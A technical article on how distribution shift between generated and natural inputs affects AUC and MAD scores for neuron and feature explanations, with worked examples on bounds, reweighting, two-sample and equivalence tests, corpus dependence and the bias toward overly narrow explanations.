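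The proof uses only events of the form "above a" and "at least a". The largest difference in the probability of such events, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, therefore also limits the AUC error. This distance is never larger than d and is easier to estimate from a small sample. Astolfi and colleagues used it to compare how much a concept appears to contribute to a network's predictions when real pictures define the concept and when generated ones do. The difference was highly significant for all three generators (p < 10⁻⁶), but the distances were only 0.20 to 0.32. If the distance between a unit's activations on S and N were in this range, the AUC error would be at most 0.32, however small the p-value.

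Suppose a unit's activations are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and have a mean of m on concept inputs and 0 on controls. The difference between a concept activation and a control activation then has a mean of m and a variance of 2, so the AUC is Φ(m/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Mean on N | Mean on S | AUC(N) | AUC(S) | d | MAD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
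| 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.998 | above 0.999 | 0.68 | 2 |

With means of 1 and 2, the shift makes a mediocre explanation look good. With means of 4 and 6, the activation distributions are further apart, but the AUC error is only about 0.002 because natural inputs already rank above nearly all the controls. The actual error is often much smaller than the bound, which is a worst case.

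MAD has no such bound. Suppose S and N produce the same activations, except that 1% of synthetic inputs activate the unit by an extra 1,000 control standard deviations. The total variation distance is at most 0.01, so the AUC changes by at most 0.01, but the MAD rises by 10, and larger outliers would raise it without limit. d limits the MAD error only if the unit's activations have a known minimum and maximum, in which case the error is at most d times the range divided by the controls' standard deviation.

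The bound is mainly useful for deciding what to measure on concepts that have labelled photographs. If d is small for many of these concepts, it may also be small for similar concepts without labels, provided the generator draws those equally well. The bound doesn't offer a way to correct a new explanation's score, because measuring d requires natural inputs that contain the concept, and a researcher who has those can calculate AUC(N) directly.

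### When shift reverses a ranking

If every explanation method's score is off by the same amount, the methods keep their ranking. But a generator that handles concrete explanations better than abstract ones affects some methods' scores more than others, which can change their ranking.

Suppose method A names objects, such as "coffee mug", and method B names visual patterns, such as "white areas". On natural inputs, A's explanations have an average AUC of 0.80 and B's have 0.85. The generator depicts A's concepts correctly in 95% of pictures and B's in 60%. If the correct pictures activate the units as natural ones do, and the failed pictures do no better than chance, the synthetic scores are

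A: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.785

B: 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.71

The better method now ranks last. B would stay ahead only if the generator depicted B's concepts correctly in more than 81% of pictures. Testing more neurons would make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

Something like this may have contributed to MILAN's poor results in CoSy, since its explanations are vague and the generator has trouble drawing them. On ResNet18, Kopf and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.61 for MILAN and 0.93 for INVERT. But for generator failure to explain the whole gap, the generator would have had to fail on about three quarters of MILAN's pictures. On ResNet50, where MILAN averaged 0.44, it would have had to fail on practically all of them. It seems more likely that many of MILAN's explanations were also wrong or, like "nothing", uninformative.

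Comparisons between layers have the same weakness. Kopf and colleagues found that scores were generally lower in the earlier layers of ResNet18, where neurons tend to respond to simple patterns. One possible reason is that the generator draws simple patterns badly. But in the paper's examples from an early layer, the methods mostly gave complicated labels to neurons that seemed to detect simple patterns, so bad labels explain the low scores at least as well as bad pictures do.

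Unequal errors don't always change how methods rank. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* compared three methods, and for each one the share of activating pictures was 9 to 14 percentage points lower on the aerial network than on the places network. The ranking was the same on both. The methods were at least 10 points apart on the places network, so drops that differed by at most 5 points could not reverse their order.

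### Why larger samples do not remove shift

The difference between an estimated score and AUC(N) has two parts:

estimate − AUC(N) = [estimate − AUC(S)] + [AUC(S) − AUC(N)]

The first bracket is the sampling error, which comes from using a limited number of inputs. If there are plenty of controls, it shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of synthetic inputs. The second bracket is the shift error, which does not depend on m.

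In the example with means of 1 and 2, AUC(S) is 0.92 and AUC(N) is 0.76. An estimate from 50 synthetic inputs would typically be within about 0.02 of AUC(S), and one from 5,000 would be within about 0.002. The larger sample narrows the confidence interval, but both estimates are still about 0.16 higher than AUC(N).

Mathematical guarantees about explanations have the same limitation. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats finding an explanation as the reverse of machine learning. Training searches for a network that matches human labels, while an explanation method searches for a label that matches part of a network. The paper can therefore adapt existing results on how well a network's performance on its training data carries over to new data.

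Their main theorem applies to methods that choose from a finite list of K candidate concepts. It guarantees, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, that the score of every candidate on a sample of n inputs is within r of its true value. One of the scores they consider is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit is active exactly when the concept is present. For this score,

r = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

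In the proof, each candidate's estimated score has a probability of at most δ/K of differing from its true score by more than r, so the probability that this happens for any of the K candidates is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true score of the chosen concept is at most 2r below that of the best candidate.

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023. For AUC, r must be divided by √(ρ(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. This makes r 0.046 if half the inputs contain the concept and 0.73 if one in 1,000 does. An r of 0.73 is useless for a score between 0 and 1. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, the error also shrinks roughly as 1/√n, but for a concept this rare, AUC takes far more inputs to settle than accuracy does.

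A generator can make half of the synthetic inputs contain the concept, however rare it is in nature. But the theorem assumes that the inputs are drawn independently from the distribution on which the true score is defined, so if the concept inputs come from S, it guarantees only that the estimate is close to AUC(S). The formula for r does not include the difference between S and N. The error relative to AUC(N) can be as large as r + d, and adding inputs reduces only r.

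Yan and colleagues also measure how stable an explanation is. They resample a dataset 100 times, drawing inputs with replacement, and run the explanation method on each version. For a ResNet50 neuron, CLIP-Dissect chose its most frequent concept in 67% of the versions on average. Network Dissection, an older method that uses labelled regions of images, did so in 79%. They then collect the most frequent concepts into a set and prove a minimum probability that the set contains the best concept. The proof assumes that the best concept is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin.

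Resampling is a good way to find explanations that depend on a few favorable pictures. But resampling 50 generated close-ups only yields those same close-ups, so an explanation can be stable across resamples and still fail on other photographs. Natural data can have the same problem. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron that supposedly detects cloudy areas in chest X-rays but really responds to one hospital's markings. If the markings and the cloudy areas always occurred together in the dataset, neither resampling it nor drawing a larger sample from it would reveal the mistake.

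### Reweighting synthetic inputs

A common statistical correction for shift is importance weighting. Each synthetic input x gets the weight

w(x) = (probability of x under N) / (probability of x under S)

so that kinds of input that the generator draws too rarely count for more. The weighted average over synthetic inputs then estimates the average over natural ones.

Suppose 90% of generated pictures show a mug in full view and 10% show one half hidden, while natural photographs are split equally. A unit ranks the fully visible mugs above 95% of the controls and the half-hidden ones above 60%, whether the pictures are generated or natural. The unweighted synthetic AUC is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915, but AUC(N) is 0.775. The weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for full views and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for half-hidden mugs. The weighted AUC is

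0.9 × 0.56 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.60 = 0.775

which is correct, apart from rounding in the weights. The price is a larger sampling error. Among 50 generated pictures, only about five would show half-hidden mugs, and those five would carry half of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the 50 pictures are worth about 18 equally weighted ones. More pictures do help here, because the weights have already dealt with the shift.

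The correction fails when S and N do not overlap enough. If the generator never draws a half-hidden mug, there are no such pictures to weight more heavily. Every picture shows a full view and has the same weight, so the weighted AUC is 0.95 however many pictures the generator produces. The true weights would reveal the missing views because they would average 0.5 instead of 1, but researchers often rescale weights to average 1, which hides the problem.

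The weights are also hard to estimate, because nobody knows the probability of a particular photograph. A common solution is to train a classifier to tell synthetic inputs from natural ones and convert its predictions into weights. If generated pictures have a recognisable pattern of pixels, the classifier separates the two groups perfectly and the weights become useless, even if the pattern doesn't affect the unit.

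A researcher can avoid this by using weights based on a few properties that probably matter to the unit, such as the mug's size and how much of it is hidden. This requires knowing how common each combination of these properties is among natural mug photographs, and it assumes that the unit responds equally to generated and natural mugs of the same size and visibility. Testing that assumption requires some natural mug photographs.

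## Comparing synthetic inputs with a natural reference distribution

For concepts that already have labelled photographs, researchers can measure how closely synthetic inputs agree with natural ones. They can compare them in three places:

- **Input check:** do the synthetic inputs resemble natural inputs that contain the same concept?
- **Activation check:** does the unit respond alike to both?
- **Score check:** do correct explanations score higher than wrong ones?

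Practical input checks compare only a few summary properties, so they cannot prove that the synthetic and natural distributions are identical. If they could, the total variation bound would guarantee a correct score for every unit in every network, apart from sampling error. An activation check covers only the units researchers test, but it can show that a score is accurate even when the synthetic and natural images look different.

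A score check shows whether scores separate good explanations from bad ones, but scores can do this well even when they are all too high or too low. Suppose synthetic inputs raise the AUC of correct explanations from 0.80 to 0.95 and that of wrong ones from 0.50 to 0.65. The gap is still 0.30, but a score of 0.65 could mislead readers into thinking a wrong explanation is somewhat right.

Kopf and colleagues ran one check of each kind on CoSy.

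### Resemblance between the inputs

For the input check, Kopf and colleagues picked 50 random ImageNet classes and generated 50 pictures per class with each of five prompts and two generators, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade. They compared these with photographs of the same class using CLIP, a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. They repeated the comparison on 50 classes of Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. The average similarities between synthetic and natural pictures were:

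| Prompt | ImageNet, Stable Diffusion XL | ImageNet, Stable Cascade | Places365, Stable Diffusion XL | Places365, Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a [concept] | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| a painting of [concept] | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| photo of [concept] | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| realistic photo of [concept] | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| realistic photo of a close up of [concept] | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

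Paintings rank last in every comparison, so the measure detects a large difference in style. The other four prompts are nearly tied. On ImageNet, Stable Diffusion XL's close-ups score better than "photo of" by only 0.01, while the standard deviation between classes is 0.08. On a second measure, Euclidean distance, "photo of" is slightly better (7.94 against 7.97, where lower is better). The evidence for using close-ups as the default is therefore weak.

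It is also unclear whether 0.72 is high, since two photographs of the same class aren't identical either. Let SN be the average similarity between a synthetic picture and a natural one, SS the average between two synthetic pictures and NN the average between two natural ones. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between the average synthetic embedding and the average natural embedding is

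SS + NN − 2 × SN

For close-ups from Stable Diffusion XL, Kopf and colleagues report an SS of 0.89. With an SN of 0.72, the squared distance is NN − 0.55. They don't report NN, although the experiment already included the photographs needed to calculate it. The squared distance would be 0.05 if NN were 0.60, with the two averages nearly coinciding, but 0.25 if NN were 0.80. An SN of 0.72 is compatible with both values of NN.

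### Classifier two-sample tests

Comparing averages misses any difference that leaves the averages alone. A classifier two-sample test is a more flexible input check, because it trains a classifier to find whatever difference it can. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Label the inputs by source, for example 0 for natural and 1 for synthetic, with equal numbers of each.
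2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate how likely an accuracy this high would be if both sources had the same distribution.

If the synthetic and natural inputs have identical distributions, a classifier trained to tell them apart has a 50% chance of being right on each test input. For n test inputs, its accuracy is approximately normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Splitting CoSy's 50 synthetic mug images and ImageNet's 50 natural ones into equal training and test sets would leave 50 test images and a standard deviation of 0.07. At the usual 5% level, the classifier would need an accuracy of about 62% to provide evidence of a difference.

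A test this small misses a lot. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for its power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.5 + ε, at the 5% level,

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

If the true accuracy is 55%, the power is 17% with 50 test pictures and 94% with 1,000. In the paper, to "accept" the hypothesis of equal distributions means only to "fail to reject" it.

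A classifier's accuracy at telling synthetic inputs from natural ones gives only a lower limit on how much the two distributions differ, however large the test set. With equal numbers from both sources, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the distributions. If a classifier's true accuracy is 55%, D is at least 0.10, but it could be much larger because a better classifier might reach 90%. The 55% result therefore doesn't provide the upper limit on D needed to bound the error of an explanation score.

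A result about the inputs as a whole also may not apply to a particular unit. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) studies how to tell whether a language model was trained on a given set of texts, which requires comparable texts that it was not trained on. When GPT-4 paraphrased the originals, a small classifier with the GPT-2 architecture separated paraphrases from originals with an AUC of 0.99. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.76, partly because words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in the paraphrases. This difference would probably affect a unit that responds to connecting words, but there is no obvious reason for it to affect a unit that detects Arabic script.

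A near-pass on the classifier test can also mislead, because a network can apparently respond differently to two sets of text that a classifier can barely tell apart. Zhao and colleagues randomly divided one blogger's posts into several sets, trained a language model further on one of them, and compared two sets the model had not seen. In the most similar case, the classifier could hardly tell the two apart (AUC 0.52), but a score based on how well the language model predicted each text differed between them (p = 0.002). Several passages came from the same post, so they weren't independent and the p-value may exaggerate the evidence. The score also combines several measurements and is not the activation of one unit.

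### Agreement between activations

An activation check avoids both problems by measuring the unit itself. Kopf and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet18, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet and ViT-B/16). For 50 random classes in each network, they recorded the activation of the class's output neuron on 50 synthetic pictures and on natural pictures of that class, then calculated the MAD between the two groups. The median MAD was slightly above zero in every network. They call this difference small because zero lies within one standard deviation.

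That argument does not establish that the shift is negligible. The standard deviation measures how much the 50 classes differ from one another, and the uncertainty of their average is much smaller. Suppose the 50 MAD values have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. Zero is well within one standard deviation of the mean, but the standard error is 1/√50 ≈ 0.14, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58 and excludes zero. With 50 classes, any mean between about 0.28 and 1 standard deviation would satisfy Kopf and colleagues' criterion and still differ significantly from zero.

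The criterion also becomes easier to meet as agreement gets worse. If synthetic pictures raised activation by 3 in half of the neurons and lowered it by 3 in the other half, the mean shift would be 0 and the standard deviation about 3, so the criterion would be met even though every neuron shifted by a large amount.

A unit can have the same mean activation on synthetic and natural inputs but different AUCs. Suppose every synthetic mug produces an activation of 2, while half the natural mugs produce 0 and half produce 4. Both means are 2, so the MAD between them is 0. If every control produces 1, however, the synthetic AUC is 1 and the natural AUC is 0.5. Comparing the ranks of the activations would also miss the difference, because a natural mug is equally likely to be above or below a synthetic one. Lopez-Paz and Oquab observed a related failure when they compared samples from a normal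 distribution with samples from a Student's t-distribution, which has the same centre but heavier tails. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which uses the same pairwise comparisons as AUC, did worst of all the tests they tried. An activation check should therefore compare the whole distributions, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, or calculate the AUC of both groups against the same controls.

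The shift probably matters little for the output neurons. On ResNet18, their activations on synthetic pictures of the right class average 6.5 control standard deviations above the control mean, so slightly lower activations on natural pictures would barely change the AUC. For a less selective unit, such as the earlier one with a mean of 1 on natural inputs, a rise to 1.3 would increase the AUC from 0.76 to 0.82.

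### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test has the wrong default for this purpose because it assumes no difference. A researcher who tests very few pictures will usually find no difference even if one exists. With enough pictures, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

In equivalence testing, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and then reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the true difference is at least that large. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to calculating a 90% confidence interval and declaring equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin.

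Suppose the margin for the average MAD is 0.5 in either direction, and that the observed mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 1, as before. The conclusion depends on the number of classes:

| Classes | 95% interval | Different from zero? | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.42 to 1.02 | not shown | −0.28 to 0.88 | not shown |
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.58 | yes | 0.06 to 0.54 | not shown |
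| 100 | 0.10 to 0.50 | yes | 0.13 to 0.47 | yes |

With 10 classes, the data are too few to support either conclusion. With 100, the shift is real and also small enough to accept.

The researcher has to fix the margin before looking at the data. Someone who saw the interval for 50 classes first could choose a margin of 0.6 and claim equivalence. The margin should depend on how the scores will be used. If a researcher trusts explanations with an AUC above 0.9 and would accept some with a natural AUC of 0.85, a margin of 0.05 on the AUC makes sense. A margin on the MAD is harder to justify, since the same shift in activation can change the AUC a lot or hardly at all.

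Synthetic and natural inputs can be equivalent on average but differ for individual units, and testing single units takes more data. With 50 synthetic and 50 natural images and equal standard deviations, the standard error of the difference in means is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 standard deviations. The 90% interval extends 0.33 either side of the observed difference, so a test can show equivalence within a margin of 0.5 only if the observed difference is smaller than 0.17. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, which is barely enough for this test.

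### Correct and random explanations

In the score check, Kopf and colleagues gave 50 output neurons in each network either their true class name or a randomly chosen one. The averages and standard deviations were:

| Network | AUC, true | AUC, random | MAD, true | MAD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.21 | 6.46 ± 2.07 | −0.11 ± 0.79 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 ± 0.08 | 0.44 ± 0.22 | 7.11 ± 1.82 | −0.19 ± 0.73 |
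| GoogLeNet | 0.99 ± 0.07 | 0.48 ± 0.23 | 7.74 ± 2.14 | −0.06 ± 0.78 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.22 | 13.12 ± 3.19 | 0.09 ± 1.10 |

The random AUCs are also evidence that these neurons do not respond to pictures merely because they are generated. All four averages are slightly below 0.5. For ResNet18, the 95% interval for the average is about 0.41 to 0.53, which is consistent with only a small general effect at these neurons. Hidden units might behave differently. When Kopf and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target class excluded, the random averages were between 0.49 and 0.52.

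Synthetic pictures activate a neuron slightly more than natural ones when they show the neuron's own class, but not when they show another class. Together with the activation check, this pattern is more consistent with a generator that draws unusually clear examples of each class than with neurons responding to some trace that all generated pictures share.

If the AUCs of random explanations on ResNet18 are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation implies that about one wrong explanation in 15 scores above 0.78. Some random labels are probably closely related to the right one, and because all 50 pictures for a label show the same thing, a chance resemblance raises the activations on all of them. The average score of wrong explanations is a fair baseline for comparing methods over many neurons, but the upper end of the distribution is more relevant when deciding whether to accept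 a single explanation.

The true explanations have an average AUC of 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.09. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, at least one neuron must have scored far below the average. One neuron at 0.37 and 49 at 0.99 would produce almost exactly these figures. The cause could be an ambiguous class name such as "crane", which ImageNet uses for two classes.

Kopf and colleagues also repeated the image generation with ten random seeds for each of six classes. The average AUC was 0.998, and the lowest class average was 0.992, for "beer bottle". The scores are therefore repeatable, but this doesn't show that the synthetic images represent real ones, since a generator that always left out half-hidden bottles would give equally repeatable scores.

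### Choosing the natural reference

All of these checks depend on which natural inputs researchers treat as the standard. In the input check, switching from ImageNet to Places365 changed Stable Diffusion XL's best prompt and lowered its best similarity from 0.72 to 0.64. The generator could be worse at scenes, or photographs of a kind of place could vary more than photographs of a kind of object. Determining whether the generator is worse would require NN for both datasets.

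In text, the choice of dataset can change what a unit seems to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, passed 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT and looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of online novels described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

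Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, knowing which corpus each set came from but not whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets containing the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the 29 random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Random directions in BERT's activations produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%), so a clear pattern in the top sentences is weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own.

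Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the narrowness of each corpus. A simple linear classifier could tell the four corpora apart with high accuracy using BERT's representations of their sentences. This amounts to a classifier two-sample test, and all four corpora are natural text, so natural inputs can fail such a test too. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction tend to have something in common.

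The explanation "questions about the meaning of songs" could still be true despite these results. Wikipedia contains few such questions, and neuron 221 might respond to them wherever they occur. The explanation's precision would then hold in every corpus, but its recall, the share of activating inputs that fit it, would be high on Quora and almost zero on Wikipedia. A synthetic score would not reveal this difference, because it uses inputs that fit the explanation and gives little information about what else activates the neuron.

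A more varied corpus may reduce the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote a particular next word, using examples from the Pile, a large corpus built from many smaller datasets. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two of those datasets, so a consistent pattern across them is more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

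### Natural scores on four corpora

The corpus also affects numerical scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues scored explanations of SAE features on the Pile, C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and computer code. They took features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and sampled 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each corpus. They used only natural text, with a language model as the judge.

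The corpus partly determined which features could be scored. Of 300 features sampled from Pythia, 258 activated at least once on the Pile sample and 215 on the Wikipedia sample. Only 190 activated on all four samples.

Average scores looked fairly stable. In the detection test, a language model reads an explanation and decides which passages fit it. On Pythia, the average AUC of these decisions was 0.66 on the Pile and 0.69 on code. In the simulation test, the language model predicts activation strengths, and the score is their correlation with the real ones. This score fell from 0.71 on the Pile to 0.57 on code.

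The scores of individual features were much less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. At 1, every feature keeps its score when the conditions change. Near 0, a feature's score under one condition is almost no guide to its score under another. They regard values below 0.5 as poor. The figures below are for Pythia, then Apertus:

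| Score | New corpus | New random examples, same corpus | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Simulation | 0.03, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Purity (do the strongest activations fall on passages that fit?) | 0.12, 0.11 | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |
| Fuzzing (do the marked tokens fit?) | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Agreement is about as poor when only the random examples change as when the corpus changes. Much of the disagreement between corpora is therefore probably noise, and the "new corpus" column doesn't prove that features mean different things in different kinds of text. Van der Ben and colleagues make a similar argument from the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, so features should hardly differ in meaning between them. They report that the ten best-scoring features on each corpus overlap at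 0.68 times the rate expected by chance. This figure is weaker evidence than the ICCs, because two random top tens from about 190 features would share only half a feature on average.

For each corpus, a language model wrote new explanations from that corpus's own examples. Because the explanations changed along with the test text, the experiment does not isolate how well a fixed explanation scores on new text. Scores also varied between random draws by more than ordinary sampling error would explain. On Pythia, the average simulation score over about 240 features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws. Independent errors would largely cancel in an average over that many features, so the draws must have differed in a way that affected many features at once.

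Paraphrasing the explanation hardly changed the detection and simulation scores when the test passages stayed the same. The instability in scores therefore seems to come mainly from the choice of passages, which researchers can address by using more of them. Detection here used ten activating passages and ten others per feature.

This noise limits any comparison between synthetic and natural scores. Suppose a natural score has an ICC of 0.18, the figure for detection on Pythia with new random examples. Even a perfectly accurate measure of each explanation's quality would be expected to correlate with that score at only √0.18, or about 0.42, by a standard result on measurement error. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.4 between synthetic and natural scores might blame the generator when the cause was noise in the natural scores. Calculating the natural score twice, on separate samples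 from the same corpus, shows how much agreement is possible.

Even with enough text to remove the noise, some units' natural scores would still differ between corpora, so the error of a synthetic score would depend on which corpus is the reference. Suppose a fixed explanation has a natural AUC of 0.95 on forum questions and 0.55 on novels, against the same controls, and a synthetic AUC of 0.85. The synthetic score is 0.10 too low for the forum and 0.30 too high for the novels. For an equal mixture of the two, the natural AUC is 0.75, so the synthetic score is 0.10 too high.

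## Why synthetic scores favour explanations that are too narrow

Comparing a unit's responses to synthetic images and photographs of dogs can show whether it responds similarly to both. But neither kind of image can show whether the unit also responds to cats. Synthetic scores are therefore too high for explanations that name only part of what activates a unit.

### Precision and recall

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six animal pictures and a unit that activates only on pets. A larger version shows the effect on AUC. Suppose a natural dataset has 1,000 photographs: 50 of dogs, 50 of cats, 100 of other animals and 800 without animals. The unit's activation is 1 on all 100 photographs of dogs and cats and 0 on the rest.

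For three possible explanations, precision (the share of concept inputs that activate the unit) and recall (the share of activating inputs that contain the concept) are:

- **"Dog":** all 50 dogs activate the unit, so precision is 50/50 = 1. Only 50 of the 100 activating photographs show dogs, so recall is 50/100 = 0.5.
- **"Pet":** all 100 pets activate the unit and nothing else does, so both are 100/100 = 1.
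- **"Animal":** 100 of the 200 animals activate the unit, so precision is 100/200 = 0.5. Every activating photograph shows an animal, so recall is 100/100 = 1.

"Dog" is too narrow an explanation of the unit, and "animal" is too broad. "Dog" is still a good explanation for someone who wants to use the unit to find every dog, which requires high precision. Someone who concludes that a photograph shows a dog because the unit activates needs high recall, and would be wrong half the time.

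Intersection over union (IoU) penalises both errors. It is the number of inputs that contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both. This gives 50/(50 + 100 − 50) = 0.5 for "dog", 100/(100 + 100 − 100) = 1 for "pet" and 100/(200 + 100 − 100) = 0.5 for "animal".

Now suppose a researcher scores the same explanations as CoSy does, with a perfect generator. Its pictures activate the unit exactly as natural photographs of the concept would, and half of its animals are pets, as in the dataset. The controls are the 1,000 photographs, of which 10% activate the unit. With ties counted as half, the AUCs are:

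- **"Dog":** every synthetic dog has an activation of 1, which is higher than 90% of the controls and ties with the other 10%. The AUC is 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95.
- **"Pet":** every synthetic pet also has an activation of 1, so the AUC is again 0.95.
- **"Animal":** the half that are pets have an AUC of 0.95. The other half have an activation of 0, which ties with 90% of the controls and loses to the rest, for an AUC of 0.9/2 = 0.45. The average is 0.70.

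The AUC exposes "animal" but cannot distinguish "dog" from "pet". For any unit with activations of 0 and 1, if P is the precision on the synthetic inputs and f is the share of controls that activate the unit,

AUC = ½ + (P − f)/2

MAD = (P − f) / √(f(1 − f))

The value of f is the same for every explanation of a unit, so both measures rank its explanations by precision alone.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | AUC | MAD | IoU | Correlation |
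|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The last column is the correlation between the unit's activations and the presence of the concept over the 1,000 photographs. Like IoU, it requires knowing which photographs contain the concept.

A narrow explanation can even score higher than a better one. Suppose the unit activates on all 50 dogs but only 40 of the 50 cats. Then f is 0.09, and the precision of "pet" falls to 0.9. "Dog" now has a higher AUC than "pet" (0.955 against 0.905), although its IoU is lower (0.56 against 0.90). For this reason, a method such as Zaigrajew and colleagues' LINE, which searches for the label whose synthetic pictures activate a neuron most, may choose a narrow label.

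The controls do contain some evidence about the cats. If the unit responded only to dogs, f would be 0.05 and the AUC of "dog" would be 0.975. But a researcher who sees 0.95 cannot tell whether the missing 0.05 comes from controls that contain the concept or from controls that activate the unit for some other reason. Bayes' rule gives the missing quantity. If p is the share of natural inputs that contain the concept,

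recall = P × p / f

For "dog", this is 1 × 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. The synthetic inputs provide P and the controls provide f, but someone still has to find out how many natural photographs show a dog, a search that synthetic inputs were meant to make unnecessary.

### Explanations that are too broad

Synthetic inputs are better at exposing explanations that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates only on flying birds. The photographs that activate it most all show birds, so people who see only those would accept "bird" as the explanation. An image generator prompted with "bird" would probably also produce some birds sitting on branches. The unit would not activate on these, which would lower the explanation's score.

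This works only if the generator draws a varied set. Kopf and colleagues took two ImageNet classes, "ladybug" and "pug", and generated 50 pictures of each and of every broader category above them in the WordNet dictionary, up to "entity". They found no correlation between how broad a category was and how similar its pictures were to one another. Two starting classes are little evidence, but the result suggests that a broader prompt doesn't reliably produce more varied pictures. If 90% of the pictures for "animal" showed dogs and cats, the AUC for "animal" in the pets example would be 0.90 instead of 0.70, only a little below that of the correct explanation.

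How broad an explanation should be also depends on its use. Kopf and colleagues leave this question open, but suggest that "a round object" may be more informative than "a tennis ball" if the same network has to handle several kinds of images.

### The missing labels and extra labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two errors into tests of the measures themselves. They start with a unit and the labels of a concept that fits it, then damage the labels in one of two ways:

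- **Missing labels test:** they delete each positive label with a probability of one half, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow.
- **Extra labels test:** they add positive labels to randomly chosen inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates an explanation that is too broad.

A reliable measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1, then calculate the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. A measure passes if this share exceeds 90% in both tests, on real and simulated units.

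The real units come from eight settings:

| Data | Units |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | output neurons of ViT-B/16, including some for broader categories |
| ImageNet | 2,048 hidden neurons of ResNet50 |
| Places365 | 365 output neurons of ResNet18 |
| Places365 | 512 hidden neurons of ResNet18 |
| Bird photographs | 112 neurons trained to detect properties such as wing colour |
| Bird photographs | 112 classifiers trained on CLIP's embeddings to detect the same properties |
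| Web text | output neurons of GPT-2 small for the 500 most common tokens |
| Web text | output neurons of GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens |

The simulated units match their concept perfectly. The concept's frequency ranges from about half of all inputs to one in 10,000.

CoSy's AUC appears in the results as "Inverse AUC". It measures how well the unit's activation identifies inputs with the concept. What Oikarinen and colleagues call plain AUC measures how well the concept identifies inputs that activate the unit, and it has the opposite weakness: it passes the missing labels test but fails the extra labels test. The results for CoSy's two measures and two that pass are:

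| Measure | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC as in CoSy | 52.8% | 60% | 99.99% | 100% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 60% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
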